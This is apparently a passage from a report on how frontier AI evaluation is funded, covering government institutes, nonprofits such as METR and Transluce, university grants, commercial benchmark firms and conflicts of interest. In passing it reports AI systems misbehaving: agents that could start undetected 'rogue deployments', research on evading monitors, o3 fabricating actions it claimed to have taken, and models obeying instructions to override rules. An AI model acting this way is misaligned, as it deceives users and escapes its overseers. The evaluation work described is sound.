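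CAISI has political support. FedScoop (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". But the $28 million request was part of a budget that would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House committee's version, drawn up by June, gave the laboratories slightly less, $725.4 million. These cuts could make it harder for an expanded CAISI to borrow people and equipment from the rest of NIST.

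A draft bill described by Tech Jacks Solutions would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. If it appropriated the full amount, CAISI would have slightly more than the UK institute's current £66 million, at the exchange rate used earlier.

CAISI spends only part of its money on testing. Its aims also include helping American companies adopt AI, encouraging other countries to use American AI, and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). An institute with these aims can still test honestly, but a foreign government would have reason to ask for the evidence behind a favourable verdict on an American model or a harsh one on a Chinese model.

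The US government can be much more forceful than its voluntary framework suggests. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the administration dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, can therefore keep a model off the market for weeks, but it gives its own testers about $10 million a year to assess whether a model should be withheld.

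### What money doesn't solve

#### Pay and hiring rules

Governments rarely match AI companies' salaries, but their success in hiring varies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that UK AISI has brought top technical people into government despite lower pay. Its leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says it is designed "like a startup in the government", with early access to models and a lot of computing power. These conditions probably attract researchers who could earn more elsewhere.

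The AI Office has found hiring harder. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants, shows some of the obstacles. The office expects to fill about 40 contract posts during 2027 if the budget allows. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must know two EU languages, pass a standard EU recruitment test and be EU citizens. British and American specialists are therefore ineligible unless they also hold EU citizenship.

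The 40 posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so only some of the new employees would test models. Raising salaries would help, but the Commission could also draw on more specialists at little cost by relaxing the nationality and language rules for technical posts, or by giving more of the work to contractors, who may not be subject to those rules.

#### Budgets and contracts take longer than models

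Public money arrives slowly. In June 2026, NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. If staff discovered a new testing need that month, they might wait 16 months for new money to meet it. Fable 5, released in June 2026, lost its lead to newer models before the end of the year.

Contracting involves a similar delay. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported the call for bids on 17 July 2025, with a deadline of 25 August. That five-and-a-half-week window was longer than evaluators usually get with a new model, and the Commission still had to compare the bids and sign contracts. A government therefore has to sign contracts before a developer offers it a model, so that it can call on specialists at short notice, and it may pay for some capacity it doesn't use.

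#### Access by invitation

In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of very few organisations that had been able to examine Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

By September this access was in doubt because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The US then reversed its position, and developers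 could again share models with the UK before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. The institute costs £66 million a year, or about £180,000 a day, which comes to about £3.1 million for the 17 days. Its staff could work on released models and research in the meantime, so it did not waste all of that money. But 17 days is most of the time an evaluator might get with a model before its release, and a larger budget would not have recovered that time.

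The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants access to models to have a legal basis. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in UK law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, to require evidence of safety before release, and to restrict or stop a model's use. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee action when the institute and the developer disagree about a model's safety. The institute could therefore spend millions showing that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop its release.

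Ministers have not ruled out a law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He compared the institute with Britain's first factory inspectorate, which was created in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate had four inspectors for thousands of mills. The institute has plenty of inspectors, but its weakness is that they have no law to enforce.

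A UK law might still not be enough. As the committee acknowledges, companies in the US and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British courts. Britain could ban the sale of untested models at home, but a developer would agree to a test only if it valued British customers more than it disliked the test. The EU could impose the same ban and has a much larger market. But neither could easily compel an American company to hand over a model that the White House had told it to withhold.

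Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue instead that the institute should rely less on early access and do more to build up British testing firms, for example by setting standards for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. They also want it to lead research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. Some of this work would be useful whatever the US government did, but it would not replace testing before release, because British firms would need early access too.

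#### Results that stay secret

Governments can use classified knowledge of enemies and weapons in their tests, which UK AISI considers a special strength of government evaluators. They may then be unable to publish what they find. Secret findings can still protect people, because a developer can fix a flaw without the public hearing of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

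But outsiders can't check secret results, and other countries can't use them without an agreement to share. If five governments each ran the programme priced above and kept the results to themselves, together they would spend $42 million to $54 million on much the same work. A government could reduce this waste by publishing how it tested each model, how many attempts it made and what level of danger it found, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

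### What a small or poor country can do

Few countries have a public institute that tests frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides the UK with a similar body, including France and Japan. Another country can start one for far less than the UK spends if it tests models already on sale.

A new institute that hired five technical staff at $100,000 to $200,000 each, and ran a set of hacking tests as large as UK AISI's on 12 models a year, would spend $0.5 million to $1 million a year on wages and about $43,000 on tokens. A poor country might pay lower wages, but it would then risk losing trained staff to richer employers. The institute would not need to pay for evaluation software, because UK AISI gives away Inspect, which several other national institutes already use. If it tested only released models, it would also avoid much of the cost of protecting unreleased ones.

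A small budget is probably best spent on testing models in languages that the large institutes neglect. Developers may test their safeguards less thoroughly in Amharic or Khmer than in English, and few foreign evaluators could tell whether an answer in either language was dangerous. By the formula given earlier for uplift studies, an evaluator would need about 470 requests in each language to detect a difference between a model that complies with 5% of harmful requests in English and 10% in the local language. Assuming it costs $20 to translate and check each request, each additional language would cost about $9,500. Even a very small institute could afford to test several languages.

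The Spanish mathematics project described earlier showed that general ability is just as cheap to test. Local experts can also test whether models answer questions about national law and local medical practice accurately, and whether they produce falsehoods about an election. Errors of this kind are less dramatic than a new virus, but they may affect people in that country sooner.

An institute can learn more by joining exercises in which several countries run the same tests and compare methods. The UK and US institutes had begun joint testing by 2024. A small partner can contribute its languages and knowledge of local conditions, and in return see how experienced teams find faults in their own tests. It still needs at least a few capable staff, or it will learn little.

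A small country can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and these models have been catching up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

For the most severe dangers, a small country has to rely on others' results. It can't run a laboratory trial for every generation of models, buy unknown software flaws, or place a team inside OpenAI. It also has little bargaining power, because a developer would lose few customers by leaving its market. An EU member such as Estonia has more, because the Commission can use the whole EU market to demand access on its behalf. Small countries elsewhere could try to negotiate together, but they would need a common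 law, or at least a shared threat to restrict sales.

Relying on others' evaluations works best when the danger is the same everywhere. A careful British or American study of whether a model can help a novice make a virus is useful to every country. Relying on others works less well for cyberattacks, because a foreign institute is unlikely to build a copy of another country's electricity grid, tax system or hospital network. Many poor countries run older software that its suppliers no longer fix, so a model that poses little danger to a well-defended American bank could still disable a ministry that uses it.

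The timing is even worse. The White House said it made the September request to secure American systems first, and its partners were to wait. Countries outside the partnership had no place in the queue. They will often learn what a model can do on the day it is released, when their own institutes are only starting to test it and attackers can already use it.

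## What universities, nonprofits and private firms can afford

Evaluators outside government have no tax revenue and cannot compel developers to provide a model. Nonprofits rely mainly on donations, university groups on grants and free credits, and commercial firms on customers, who are often the developers themselves. Each funding source limits how much an evaluator can test and affects what it chooses to test.

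### What METR's money covers

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million in total funding for Canary, a collaboration with the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR.

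METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to its tax filing as summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. At that rate of spending, $17 million would last about two years. Half the spending, $4.1 million, went to salaries. The other half had to cover everything else, including benefits, contractors, offices and computing.

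The six technical employees named in the filing each received between about $152,000 and $274,000, including benefits and pay from related organisations. They are probably among METR's best-paid staff, but these figures suggest that the $100,000 to $200,000 assumed in earlier estimates is too low for senior evaluators. A team of six would cost $1.6 million a year at the top of METR's range, compared with $1.2 million at the top of the earlier range.

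In late 2025, METR was seeking about $15 million for 2026, nearly twice what it spent in 2024, with about $5 million for each of three lines of work. The first is assessing the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems, and the second is measuring and predicting the abilities that would make this possible. The third is studying how well automated monitors catch misbehaving models, including how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can be than the model it watches.

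METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff. Six METR staff are working at Anthropic. If all six are technical, that one company is using about a quarter of METR's technical staff.

Even so, METR has produced work that few governments could match. For its Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. In the same four months, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and gave away Hawk, its software for running large evaluations, which at least one government unit uses.

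METR's budget understates what this work costs because developers supply much of the computing. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". The $400,000 in credits it used in six days at OpenAI equals about 5% of its total spending in 2024.

METR also keeps its costs down by specialising. It studies whether companies could lose control of AI agents, which takes engineers and a great many tokens but no laboratory. Its spending in 2024 was less than the cost of the government testing programme estimated earlier at $8.3 million to $10.8 million.

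### Other nonprofits and a former one

Epoch AI has more money than METR had in 2024, but depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26.7 million in grants dated 2026, 98% of it from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Much of this money will pay for research on AI trends. One grant of $2.7 million is for tracking data centres. Another grant of $600,000 is for computing, and would pay for AutoformBench's test of nine models almost five times.

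SecureBio has less money and does more expensive work. It spent $4.3 million in 2024 on all its work against pandemics, including work unrelated to AI, according to Kindora's *SECUREBIO INC*, a summary of public tax data. A laboratory trial like the 2025 novice trial, at $1.9 million, would have taken 44% of that. A new set of biology questions that cost as much as LAB-Bench would have taken two-thirds.

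Adding to an existing test costs much less than building one. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant to measure how a group of experts performs on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The grant was less than a tenth of METR's $0.4 million estimate for building the test. Comparing a model with a group is more informative than comparing it with virologists working alone, because researchers can consult one another.

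The evaluator Transluce, which builds AI tools for studying other AI systems, spent $1.7 million in its first seven months, to December 2024, according to Siviq, a site that republishes tax filings. It had seven employees. Pay and benefits made up 47% of the spending, and information technology, which probably includes most of its computing, made up 28%, or $483,000.

Transluce later sought $11 million for one year. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its research, including ten times as much computing, and 15% on evaluating new models and risks of public concern. The evaluation share, $1.65 million, is less than the price of one laboratory trial. About 20% of Transluce's funding was earned revenue, which it hopes to build into a sustainable business.

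An evaluator's grants can also exceed its testing budget because they fund other work. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, won commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). That money also covers its other research and its efforts to bring more people into the field.

| Nonprofit | Income or grants | Spending | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
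| METR | $13.6 million (2024) | $8.2 million (2024) | Donations |
| Epoch AI | $26.7 million in listed grants dated 2026 | – | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million in commitments made in 2025 | – | Foundations and other funders |
| SecureBio | $7.3 million (2024) | $4.3 million (2024) | – |
| Transluce | $6.9 million (seven months of 2024) | $1.7 million (seven months of 2024) | Donations |

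The amounts are not directly comparable, because a grant or commitment announced in one year may pay for several years of work.

Apollo Research used to raise money in the same way. Open Philanthropy once gave it $2.2 million for general support, and its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) invited further donations. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. It said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026).

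Apollo raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y and set up a team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and policy work. Apollo can now grow without waiting for donors, and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a new office in Washington. But investors expect a return, and software that many companies can use is probably easier to sell at a profit than a four-month investigation of one developer. Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for an independent director who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

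### What a university grant buys

Universities already pay their professors and often their students, so a research group mainly needs outside money for tokens, extra staff and participants. A full grant of £200,000 from the UK programme described earlier is worth about $260,000. If $150,000 of that pays a researcher for a year, $110,000 remains. The group could run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 set of tests twice, but could not afford AutoformBench's $125,606 comparison. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times to see how consistent the models are would cost $320,000, more than the whole grant.

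Such grants are also hard to win. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one round drew more than 100 proposals. Developers and philanthropists set up the fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, enough for about five laboratory trials of the kind run in 2025. The university projects it supports include a University of Illinois study of hacking by agents that operate computers and a University of Toronto study of how groups of AI agents punish misconduct. Credit programmes add little for most researchers. OpenAI's 2025 programme offered at most $1,000, a fortieth of what the leaderboard's tests cost.

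A university group at Princeton produced its leaderboard with credits donated by OpenAI and tools from Transluce. Even with this support, the group skipped its most expensive run and later paused tests of new models.

Such a leaderboard is probably hard to keep up to date because of the labor involved as well as the cost of tokens. The tests cost about $4,400 per model on average, so adding one model a month would cost about $53,000 a year at 2025 prices. Somebody also has to repair the software, read the transcripts and replace outdated tests. Universities tend to reward new papers more than this maintenance, and the students who do it leave when they graduate.

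A university group can study open-weight models in more depth. The hardware for a trillion-parameter model costs about $29,000 a month, as estimated earlier, so the $110,000 left from the grant would pay for nearly four months of work with full access to the weights.

Researchers can also use data that others have already paid for. Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used data published by Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis to study the cost of testing, so they did not have to buy the runs themselves. For science questions alone, the data gave them 138 prices covering 93 models.

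### Studies that cost almost nothing

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) shows how much two researchers at Kenyon College, a small college in Ohio, can learn from short prompts. They tested whether an emotional but irrelevant story would change a model's decision when the rules were clear. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 applies to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. One version of the prompt adds a story of hardship and danger. Another adds a passage of similar length on a neutral topic, such as a botanical garden. A third raises the score to 700, which should change the answer.

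Nine scenarios in healthcare, finance and education, each with 18 variants, made 162 prompts for eight models. The stories had almost no effect. Chun and Elkins measured the difference with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the approval rate with the emotional text and p₂ is the rate with the neutral text. The measured h was 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in earlier studies of people. If the approval rate were about 50%, an h of 0.003 would be a change of roughly 0.15 percentage points, and an h of 0.3 would be a change of roughly 15 points. However, seven of the eight models obeyed a direct instruction to approve the application regardless of the rules.

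One pass through all the prompts takes 1,296 calls. If each call used 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens at Claude Fable 5's prices, one pass would cost about $52 and 20 passes would cost about $1,000. Running the prompts on cheaper models would cost a small fraction of that. The study is cheap because the prompts are short and software can compare each decision with the rules.

Chun and Elkins also took their human results from earlier research, which saved them one of the largest expenses in testing. Those people faced similar situations rather than the same 162 prompts, so the contrast between models and people is less certain than the finding that the models barely changed their decisions. The result applies only to decisions with explicit rules, and Chun and Elkins warn against treating it as a general claim about robustness.

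A test that costs little in cash can still require months of staff time. AI4Math, the Spanish mathematics test described earlier, cost $2,040 in cash, of which $1,750 went to prizes for a hackathon where participants wrote the problems. The paper estimates that a similar team would need about three full-time people for three to four months. At $100,000 to $200,000 a year each, their wages would total $75,000 to $200,000, or roughly 37 to 98 times the cash cost, though wages may be much lower where the team works.

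Studies on this scale can test whether a model follows written rules, treats similar people alike, works as well in Spanish as in English, or refuses harmful requests equally often in different languages. These questions have short answers that a person or program can check, and researchers need only a released model to study them. Small budgets are much less useful for measuring the most a model can do over millions of tokens, or for finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Studies on this scale also can't show what a developer's unreleased models did during training.

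### Firms that sell test results

Artificial Analysis started in 2023 as a side project while one of its founders was building a legal assistant, according to a summary on the podcast site Podverse. It later raised money from AI Grant, an investment programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Around the start of 2026, a founder told the podcast Latent Space that the company had just over 20 people and a business that was "working out pretty sustainably". It publishes a large amount of data for free and sells more detailed analysis.

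Artificial Analysis sells a subscription for small organisations at $417 a month per user, or about $5,000 a year, according to the German version of its price page, *Zugang zu weltweit führenden Analysen zu KI*. The company would need to sell 400 to 800 of these subscriptions to pay 20 people $100,000 to $200,000 a year each, before spending anything on tokens. It also sells larger contracts, at individually negotiated prices, to test models and hardware for a customer's own uses.

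Artificial Analysis says it has tested more than 500 models and used over 1 trillion tokens, 400 times as many as the Princeton leaderboard's 2.5 billion. A trillion tokens would have cost $16 million at the leaderboard's average of $16 per million, or $350,000 at the 35 cents per million that Google achieved in the project described earlier. The actual cost depends on how many of the tokens were used on cheap models and how many were cached or free.

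Businesses mostly want to know which model is good enough for their work, how fast it runs and what it costs, so Artificial Analysis concentrates on these questions. It runs the tests itself because developers prompt their models in different ways and may choose examples that make them look good. It also opens accounts that aren't in its own name, so that a developer can't give it a better model than ordinary customers get. This precaution costs little, but it works only once a model is on sale.

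Other firms earn far more. Arena, formerly LMArena, lets people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Arena's revenue reached a rate of $100 million a year in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025. That is more than UK AISI's budget of £66 million (about $86 million). Sacra infers that Arena's early revenue came mainly from a few large customers, including frontier developers, who pay more as they run more comparisons.

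Design Arena runs a similar business with about ten employees. Sacra reports that Design Arena's consumer product is free and had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, while developers pay for private evaluations and data on what people prefer. Both sets of figures come from an outside researcher, not company accounts. Even if Arena's revenue is half the estimate, customers are willing to pay a great deal for evaluation. But they are paying to learn which answers people like, and a popular answer may still be wrong or dangerous.

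Contract evaluators can answer safety questions if a customer asks them to. Epoch AI lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. It developed the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI and later audited the benchmark's data. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. It prefers projects it can publish. A firm without donors may find it harder to turn down a well-paid test whose results will stay private.

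Governments also pay independent evaluators. METR, Transluce and Epoch AI have all done work for the EU AI Office, and the UK institute also supports METR. This money lets evaluators study dangers that few businesses would pay to investigate. It also means that governments looking for outside help often turn to the same few organisations, whose staff divide their time between governments and developers.

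### Journalists, consumer groups and campaigners

Investigating companies usually costs journalists and campaigners less than testing models would. Reports such as The Information's on OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, or Axios' on shorter testing times, require sources, time and sometimes lawyers, but little spending on model usage.

Public records are even cheaper. Nonprofits must file accounts like the METR ones described above, and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, puts them online for free. Bak-Coleman used public sources to build an interactive chart of links between AI companies, charities and evaluators. He points out, for example, that a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. He made the chart with extensive help from AI while applying for jobs, and he asks readers to report mistakes. A chart like this can show a possible conflict of interest, but not whether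 it changed a result.

Journalists and campaigners more often rely on others for technical results. TechCrunch's reporting on the rising cost of benchmarks drew on tests by Artificial Analysis. According to Transluce, TechCrunch and Ars Technica covered its finding that OpenAI's o3 made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. The Future of Life Institute cites METR's warnings about its limited access to o3. Such groups can publicize a result widely, but they usually can't check it themselves.

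A consumer group could still run a useful test of a product on the market. It might ask a chatbot 400 questions about tenants' rights and pay a lawyer $100 an hour to check the answers. At six minutes each, checking would cost $4,000, and the error rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The tokens for 400 short answers would cost a few dollars. Writing fair questions would take more time, but a group that already advises tenants has plenty of real ones.

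### Are outsiders priced out?

*Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a TechCrunch report that the cost of benchmarking was making it hard for start-ups and university laboratories to reproduce developers' results. Its main example was OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that cost Artificial Analysis $2,767 to run on seven benchmarks. Many research groups could pay that once, but testing every new model, with enough repeated runs to trust small differences in scores, is much harder to afford.

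Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues offer a way to test the stronger claim that only developers can now afford rigorous evaluation. They estimated how quickly scores would have improved if spending on each test had stayed the same. On graduate-level science questions, scores would have risen about half as fast, so an outsider with a fixed budget would have missed about half the progress. Higher spending explained much less of the improvement in competition mathematics and software repair.

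Developers can also spend sums on record-setting benchmark runs that few outsiders could match. Gundlach and colleagues say that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Repeating 40 of those tasks would have cost $120,000, more than the $110,000 left for computing in the grant example.

| Cash available | What an outsider can do | What remains out of reach |
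|---|---|---|
| $50 to $5,000 | Short-answer tests, checks in neglected languages, one set of hacking tasks on one model | Broad comparisons of agents, rare failures |
| $40,000 to $130,000 | One comparison of several models as agents, or months of work on an open-weight model | Many repeats, laboratory trials |
| $2 million to $5 million a year | A small specialist team, or one laboratory trial with some computer-based tests | Both of these with every new generation of models |
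| About $15 million a year | Assessments across several developers, if they give access and free credits | Long investigations at list prices, the full range of biological and cyber tests |

These cases contradict the strong form of the claim. Two researchers at a small college ran a careful experiment on eight models, and METR assessed four of the largest developers with fewer staff than many university departments have. UK AISI can afford nearly every kind of test discussed so far.

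The claim is closer to the truth for work that uses billions of tokens on the newest closed models. At list prices, the two-month investigation estimated earlier would need $4 million to $7.7 million in credits, between half and nearly all of what METR spent in 2024. A developer pays only its own computing costs to run its models, and can start before outsiders know a model exists. Outsiders can do this work only if a developer, a government or a very large donor pays for the computing and the developer grants them access.

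## Who should pay: developers, pooled funds or the public

The companies that train frontier models have far more money than the organisations that test them, and they also control access to the models. An evaluator that relies on a developer for money or access has a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody makes a threat. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be confident that they will keep their funding after an unflattering report, but its open letter doesn't name a source for the money.

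| Arrangement | Money so far | Who picks the evaluator | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | At least $1 billion expected from Anthropic over five years | The developer | The contract and the access |
| Free credits, no fee | About $400,000 for one investigation | The developer | The credits and the access |
| Donations | $13.6 million to METR in 2024 | Donors choose whom to support, developers choose whom to admit | The access |
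| Voluntary industry fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | The fund's managers | Future contributions and the access |
| Compulsory levy | None yet | A public body | The access, unless a law guarantees it |
| State-certified verifier | None yet | Probably the developer, from an approved list | The contract |
| Taxes | £66 million a year for UK AISI | The government | The access, unless a law guarantees it |

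### Direct payment

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

That is an average of $200 million a year each. Anthropic's share would be more than twice the UK institute's annual budget and 13 times what METR was seeking for 2026. But "expect to invest" is weaker than a promise, and the $1 billion is not a budget for testing Anthropic's models, because money for building capacity can pay for recruitment, training and software that Accenture also uses for other clients.

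Anthropic chose its own evaluator, Accenture, which is the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter, which requires an embedded evaluator to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would probably fail that condition. An unfavorable report could damage Accenture's relationship with Anthropic, whose product Accenture's staff and clients depend on, even if Anthropic kept paying for the evaluation.

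Accenture can afford to lose Anthropic's money. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even the whole $200 million would be only 0.3% of one year's revenue. The same payment would be many times the budget of a nonprofit such as METR. But Faculty depends on the agreement much more than Accenture as a whole does, and Faculty's managers will decide how to word the findings.

Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better and is paying directly because neither exists yet. This is a reasonable defence for 2026, since waiting for a fund would have meant doing less evaluation, but it becomes weaker each year that Anthropic and its competitors don't create one.

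A contract can reduce the pressure if the developer pays in advance for a fixed term, gives up the right to cancel because of the findings, and guarantees the evaluator's right to publish. These terms would protect the current assessment, but an evaluator that wanted a second contract would still have a reason to soften its criticism.

### Free credits without a fee

Gyges objects to METR's policy of refusing cash from AI companies but accepting free tokens, because tokens are the main product these companies sell and so are worth cash. He argues that an organisation receiving millions of dollars' worth of a company's product is not financially independent of it, though he doesn't suspect METR of reselling the tokens.

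Credits usually cost a developer less than their list price, which also has to cover research, staff and profit. If chips and electricity made up 40% of the price, the $400,000 in credits that METR's team used at OpenAI would have cost the company $160,000. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the extra cost would have been little more than the electricity. But if customers were waiting for capacity, OpenAI would have given up as much as $400,000 in sales.

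A developer can therefore give an evaluator a lot of help at a fairly low cost. Withdrawing that help saves the developer much less than the evaluator loses, because the evaluator must then buy the same tokens at list price or do less work. Credits are also valid only for the donor's models, so an evaluator with free tokens from one company and none from another will find it easier to study the first company's models and to use them as research tools. Donated credits can influence what an evaluator studies even if they never influence its conclusions.

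Even when an evaluator refuses a fee, the developer keeps other forms of control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December 2026, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access, and can request the redaction of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

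Transluce negotiated some protection. It will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees OpenAI's safety and is independent of its management. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee, which is better than leaving them all to the executives whose work it is assessing, but this doesn't help outsiders who want to check the redacted evidence.

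Disclosure is the usual safeguard when evaluators accept donated credits. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the organisation to accept them but requires it to say so in any research that uses them. A stronger safeguard would be to require developers to provide the credits. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to released models. Evaluators have less reason to feel grateful for access that a developer has to provide, though under the code the developer still sets the criteria for choosing them.

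### Donations and shared connections

Donations let evaluators refuse money from the companies they test. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that safety-minded donors also let evaluators study longer-term dangers that a commercial market for AI assurance would neglect. But he thinks this funding gives evaluators conflicts of interest and ties them closely to groups that campaign for AI safety policies.

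Many of the donors also have financial ties to the developers. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up evaluation organisations, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if a charity with oil-company money funded the organisations that inspected BP and Shell.

Gyges traces connections between METR and Anthropic through the funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. METR's more recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone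 understood where the RAND money would end up, but says he can't prove it.

Transluce's financial ties to AI developers are easier to measure because it publishes them. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves. If Transluce had followed METR's stricter rule against such donations, it would have lost more than a third of its revenue.

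The donations could bias an evaluator in more than one direction. An Anthropic employee with shares in the company might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI or a favorable one on Anthropic. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings about every developer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

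#### Jobs and family

Staff can have conflicts of interest even when their employer has none. According to Curi, one of the lead investigators of the July incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

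An evaluator that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would lose many of the people best able to recognise a misleading test. But a small field is a reason to manage conflicts of interest more carefully, and other professions have rules for doing so. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, while the forum's AEF-1 standard covers only whether staff work for a developer at the time of the evaluation.

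Bak-Coleman gives examples of what the AEF-1 checklist misses. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. On METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR reported the talks in its own list of disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites. That was apparently more than the standard required, which suggests the checklist's question is too narrow.

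The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a stake held by a developer's competitor, but it does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds its shares or has any control. A possible rule for such cases comes from American heart-disease guidelines, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

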